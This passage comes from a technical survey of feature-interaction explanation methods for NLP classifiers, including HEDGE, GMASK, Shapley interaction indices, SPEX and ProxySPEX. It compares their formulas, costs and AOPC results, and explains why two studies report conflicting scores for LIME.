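As printed, step 3 minimises the signed index, so it treats redundancy as weaker than no interaction. If the class score is the logit of the predicted label, the index is −2 for "superb, brilliant", 0 for the sum, +2 for "must see" and +4 for "not good". In a text with all four pairs, step 3 would split the redundant pair first and "not good" last, which is sensible for finding phrases. But a reader can't tell from the hierarchy whether a cut separates redundant words or unrelated ones.

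The time needed to compute the exact index between spans grows exponentially with the number of spans. HEDGE therefore considers only two neighbouring spans, which leaves four subsets and 16 classifier outputs per possible cut. Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans from the bottom up, but this worked worse because the many small spans at the start make the estimates less accurate and the errors accumulate.

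Two of their experiments test the phrases themselves. In the first, they moved the words of each text's highest-scored span to random positions in the text. This lowered the probability of BERT's predicted label by 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB, compared with 0.020 and 0.050 for an LSTM, so BERT apparently relies more on the arrangement of the words in these phrases. In the second, nine crowdworkers guessed an LSTM's predictions on 100 film reviews from the top-scored words or phrases. They were right in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 56% with KernelSHAP. For BERT, accuracy with HEDGE was only 75%.

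### Merging words that are far apart

HEDGE can only form phrases of consecutive words, but a transformer can combine words from anywhere in the text. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction. Its method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. In one example, it joins "courage" with "is inspiring". In another, from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it joins "has a" with "available".

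The method can build on any attribution method A. The interaction of groups g and h is the amount by which removing each one changes the other's score:

$$\phi_{gh} = \big|A(g) - A_{-h}(g)\big| + \big|A(h) - A_{-g}(h)\big|$$

With leave-one-out as A, both terms equal the size of the four-term interaction. The result is 0 for the sum, 4 for "must see", 4 for "superb, brilliant" and 8 for "not good". The absolute values remove the sign, so this measure alone doesn't distinguish words that depend on each other from words that can replace each other.

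The scores of the merged groups make up for this. Leave-one-out gives "must" and "see" 2 each, and the pair also gets 2. It gives "superb" and "brilliant" 0 each, but gives the pair 2. The hierarchy therefore corrects the worst fault of leave-one-out, which is that it produces a blank heat-map for a text with redundant compliments.

For a text of n words, the leave-one-out version computes (n − 1)² interaction scores, and each takes about as much computation as three classifier calls. A 20-word sentence therefore needs 361 scores and about 1,100 calls, or roughly half as many calls if the software stores earlier outputs. The LIME version reuses one set of random samples, leaving out those that contain the removed group, and stops after ten layers of merging.

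Ju and colleagues compared the methods on BERT with SST-2 and MNLI, removing 10% or 20% of the words by deletion or padding. Averaged over all these settings, AOPC rose from 52.5 to 63.6 when leave-one-out was made hierarchical, and from 62.5 to 68.5 when LIME was. The LIME comparison is less reliable because they reported the best single layer for hierarchical LIME but the best of ten runs for ordinary LIME. Layers probably differ more than repeated runs do, so choosing the best layer may account for some of LIME's gain.

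A version that merges only adjacent groups did better than plain leave-one-out on both datasets but worse than the unrestricted version. Merging at random helped slightly on the short SST-2 sentences and hardly at all on MNLI.

### GMASK: groups that span two sentences

Interactions between distant words matter most when the input is a pair of sentences. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, give the pair "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "a man playing banjo on the floor", which a classifier correctly labels as a contradiction. A method that learned a separate mask for each word ranked "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest. Their method, GMASK, put "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in its two most important groups and "man" and "a" in the unimportant ones.

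GMASK learns two sets of probabilities: φ, the probability that a word belongs to each group, and ψ, the probability that each group is the one to keep. In each training step, it draws an assignment of words to groups and a single group to keep, hides all other words, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same label. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} - \gamma_1\big[H(Z_1) + H(Z_2)\big] + \gamma_2 H(G)$$

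The first term is the cross-entropy of the original label. $H(Z_1)$ and $H(Z_2)$ are high when each sentence's words are evenly spread over the groups, which encourages groups with words from both sentences. $H(G)$ is low when one group is much more likely than the others. The score of a word is then

$$\theta_w = \sum_g \phi_w(g)\,\psi(g)$$

These masks can represent choices that independent masks, such as those in VMASK, cannot. If "superb" and "brilliant" belong to different groups, every draw keeps at most one of them. However, the last term of the objective favours a single group, so the final scores may still be high for only one of two redundant words. The output is still one number per word, although the group memberships can be inspected.

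GMASK's stated complexity is proportional to nt + t for n words and t groups, compared with n² for scoring all pairs. This advantage disappears at the size used in the experiments, where a simpler mask first reduced the input to ten words. Ten words allow at most five groups, so GMASK had up to 55 probabilities to learn, compared with 45 possible pairs.

GMASK had the highest AOPC of five methods on all four datasets when explaining BERT. It scored 0.309 on Quora, a collection of question pairs that may be paraphrases, compared with 0.232 for separate word masks and 0.199 for Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck. Its lead over L2X on e-SNLI was only 0.319 to 0.310. On an older attention-based network, the bottleneck beat GMASK on two of the four datasets. Chen and colleagues take GMASK's larger gains on BERT as a sign that BERT relies more on combinations of words.

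### Why two studies disagree about LIME

The HEDGE paper reports a higher AOPC for HEDGE (0.479) than for LIME (0.134) on BERT with SST-2. Ju and colleagues found the reverse, with averages of 62.5 for LIME and 54.7 for HEDGE. Their averages include a second dataset and other ways of removing words, but both studies also deleted the top 20% of words in SST-2 sentences. The table gives the results of that shared test on the same scale.

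| Method | HEDGE paper (2020) | Ju and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.420 |
| L-Shapley (a local approximation of Shapley values) | 0.435 | 0.456 |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.558 |

The two sets of scores differ by less than 0.05 for three of the four methods, which is unsurprising because the classifiers were trained separately and tested on different sentences. LIME's scores differ by more than 0.4, so the conflict is almost entirely about how well LIME did.

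Ju and colleagues used 2,000 samples per sentence and the LIME software's default bandwidth, while the HEDGE paper does not state its LIME settings. Ju and colleagues also reported the best of ten runs, which favours LIME, but each result is an average over hundreds of sentences and is unlikely to vary by 0.4 between runs. The HEDGE paper concludes that LIME cannot fully interpret a network as deep as BERT, since LIME scored 0.444 on the LSTM and 0.473 on a convolutional network.

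Other evidence contradicts that conclusion. LIME beat leave-one-out on BERT in all three of Atanasova and colleagues' deletion tests. In the VMASK experiments, by two of HEDGE's three developers, removing LIME's top five words from SST-2 sentences lowered the probability of an ordinary BERT classifier's label by 35.9 percentage points. Five words are about a quarter of an average sentence, so that test was only slightly more severe than deleting 20% of the words. In the GMASK paper, which shares those two authors, LIME ranks last on BERT for three of four datasets, but its AOPC values are much closer to those of the other methods.

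The 0.134 figure therefore probably reflects how that experiment ran LIME, perhaps with too few samples or an error in the code, and is not good evidence about LIME in general. With 2,000 samples, LIME was ahead of HEDGE in this test. Both studies found HEDGE only about 0.02 ahead of leave-one-out. The HEDGE paper used only the single-word scores for this comparison, so its AOPC does not measure whether the phrases are right.

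### Languages with known rules

A better way to test an interaction method is to apply it to a classifier whose interactions are known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small LSTMs to recognise valid strings in artificial languages. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest do not matter. In another, round and square brackets must close in the right order. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single symbol, and the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they are unlikely to have relied on shortcuts.

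Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and recorded the position of the partner that the rule requires, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. Random scores average about 0.5. They then applied the same measure to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Here, each word's expected partner was the word it depends on in a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Group ablation in the table extends leave-one-out to pairs by removing both words and recording the total change.

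| Language and baseline | Shapley interaction index | Integrated Hessians | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical symbols, zero vectors | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Identical symbols, samples of valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical symbols, samples of invalid strings | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Brackets, zero vectors | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Brackets, other bracket type | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
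| English sentences, zero vectors | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| English sentences, padding token | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The baseline matters at least as much as the method. With zero vectors as the baseline, the Shapley interaction index was little better than chance on brackets, but it was perfect when the baseline replaced every bracket with the other type, which keeps the string's structure valid. Integrated Hessians went from perfect to worse than random on the first language when the baseline changed from valid to invalid strings.

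These results did not carry over to English. Zero vectors were a poor choice for both artificial languages but one of the best for RoBERTa, and swapping bracket types has no known equivalent in ordinary text. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. The English scores are also harder to interpret, because RoBERTa may judge sentences without relying on the grammatical links that count as correct in the test. Jumelet and Zuidema limited the sentences to 14 words to compute the index exactly.

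### Sparse interactions in long texts

A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words and more than 1.3 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes searching them feasible by assuming that only a few of these groups matter. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods mark "never" and "fails" as positive words, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

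SPEX writes the class score as a sum with one term for every possible group of words:

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}\,F(k)$$

Here m indicates which words are present, k is a group of words, ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of words in the group that are present, and F(k) is the group's Fourier coefficient. In a two-word text, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction, the same value as the pair's entry in Integrated Hessians.

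The search borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message sent over a noisy line. SPEX chooses its masks so that the outputs give sums of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the group of words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks with some words switched between present and absent. The coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in its group, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.

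SPEX can handle inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, whereas methods that list every interaction can handle about 20. On long inputs, it predicted the model's outputs for masked texts up to 20% better than single-feature methods did. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the three sentences in its top group were exactly those that human annotators had marked as necessary.

The same researchers also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

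The accuracy measure used here, R², compares a method's predictions with the classifier's actual outputs on randomly masked texts, where each word is hidden with a probability of one half. Nearly all masked versions of a 256-word review keep between 104 and 152 words. A high R² therefore shows that a method predicts the classifier's output well when about half the words are missing, but it is little evidence that the method predicts the effect of small changes to the original.

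SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the fact that when a large group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from a group with one of the largest coefficients also had one of the largest coefficients. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output on masked texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

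"Exclusive or" breaks this pattern. Its only nonzero coefficient, apart from the constant term, belongs to the pair, so a tree that adds one word at a time gains nothing from its first step. Such rules may be rare in practice, but a method that relies on the pattern is likely to miss them.

Thies and colleagues also fit boosted trees, but compute Shapley interactions directly from them, which is much faster when the trees are deep. Their method, ProxySHAP, can then use the remaining errors to estimate interactions that the trees missed. On 54 datasets, most of them not text, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to interactions. The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups, because the bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k$ words in a text of $n$ words. They recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features,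 or when the number of samples is far above $n^{k-1}$. For groups of three in a 200-word review, the second condition requires far more than 40,000 samples.

All these methods depend on interactions being sparse, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they are not. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that interactions in large language models are highly sparse, though calculating them exactly still requires a lot of computation.

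### Making the result readable

Even 200 coefficients are far more than a reader can take in from a coloured sentence. Chen and colleagues limited HEDGE's phrases to five words in their test with crowdworkers because its top-scored spans could be very long. Because the words in their groups are not adjacent, Ju and colleagues cannot draw the groups as an ordinary tree, and they show only the newly merged group at each level. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

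Sanchez and Yu (2026) are more critical in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, although Yu also worked on SPEX. They argue that researchers still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. They also question the comparison with human annotators, who marked a set of sentences without saying how they combine. In their five-level evaluation, they rate SPEX "unaddressed" on whether different people would understand its output the same way.
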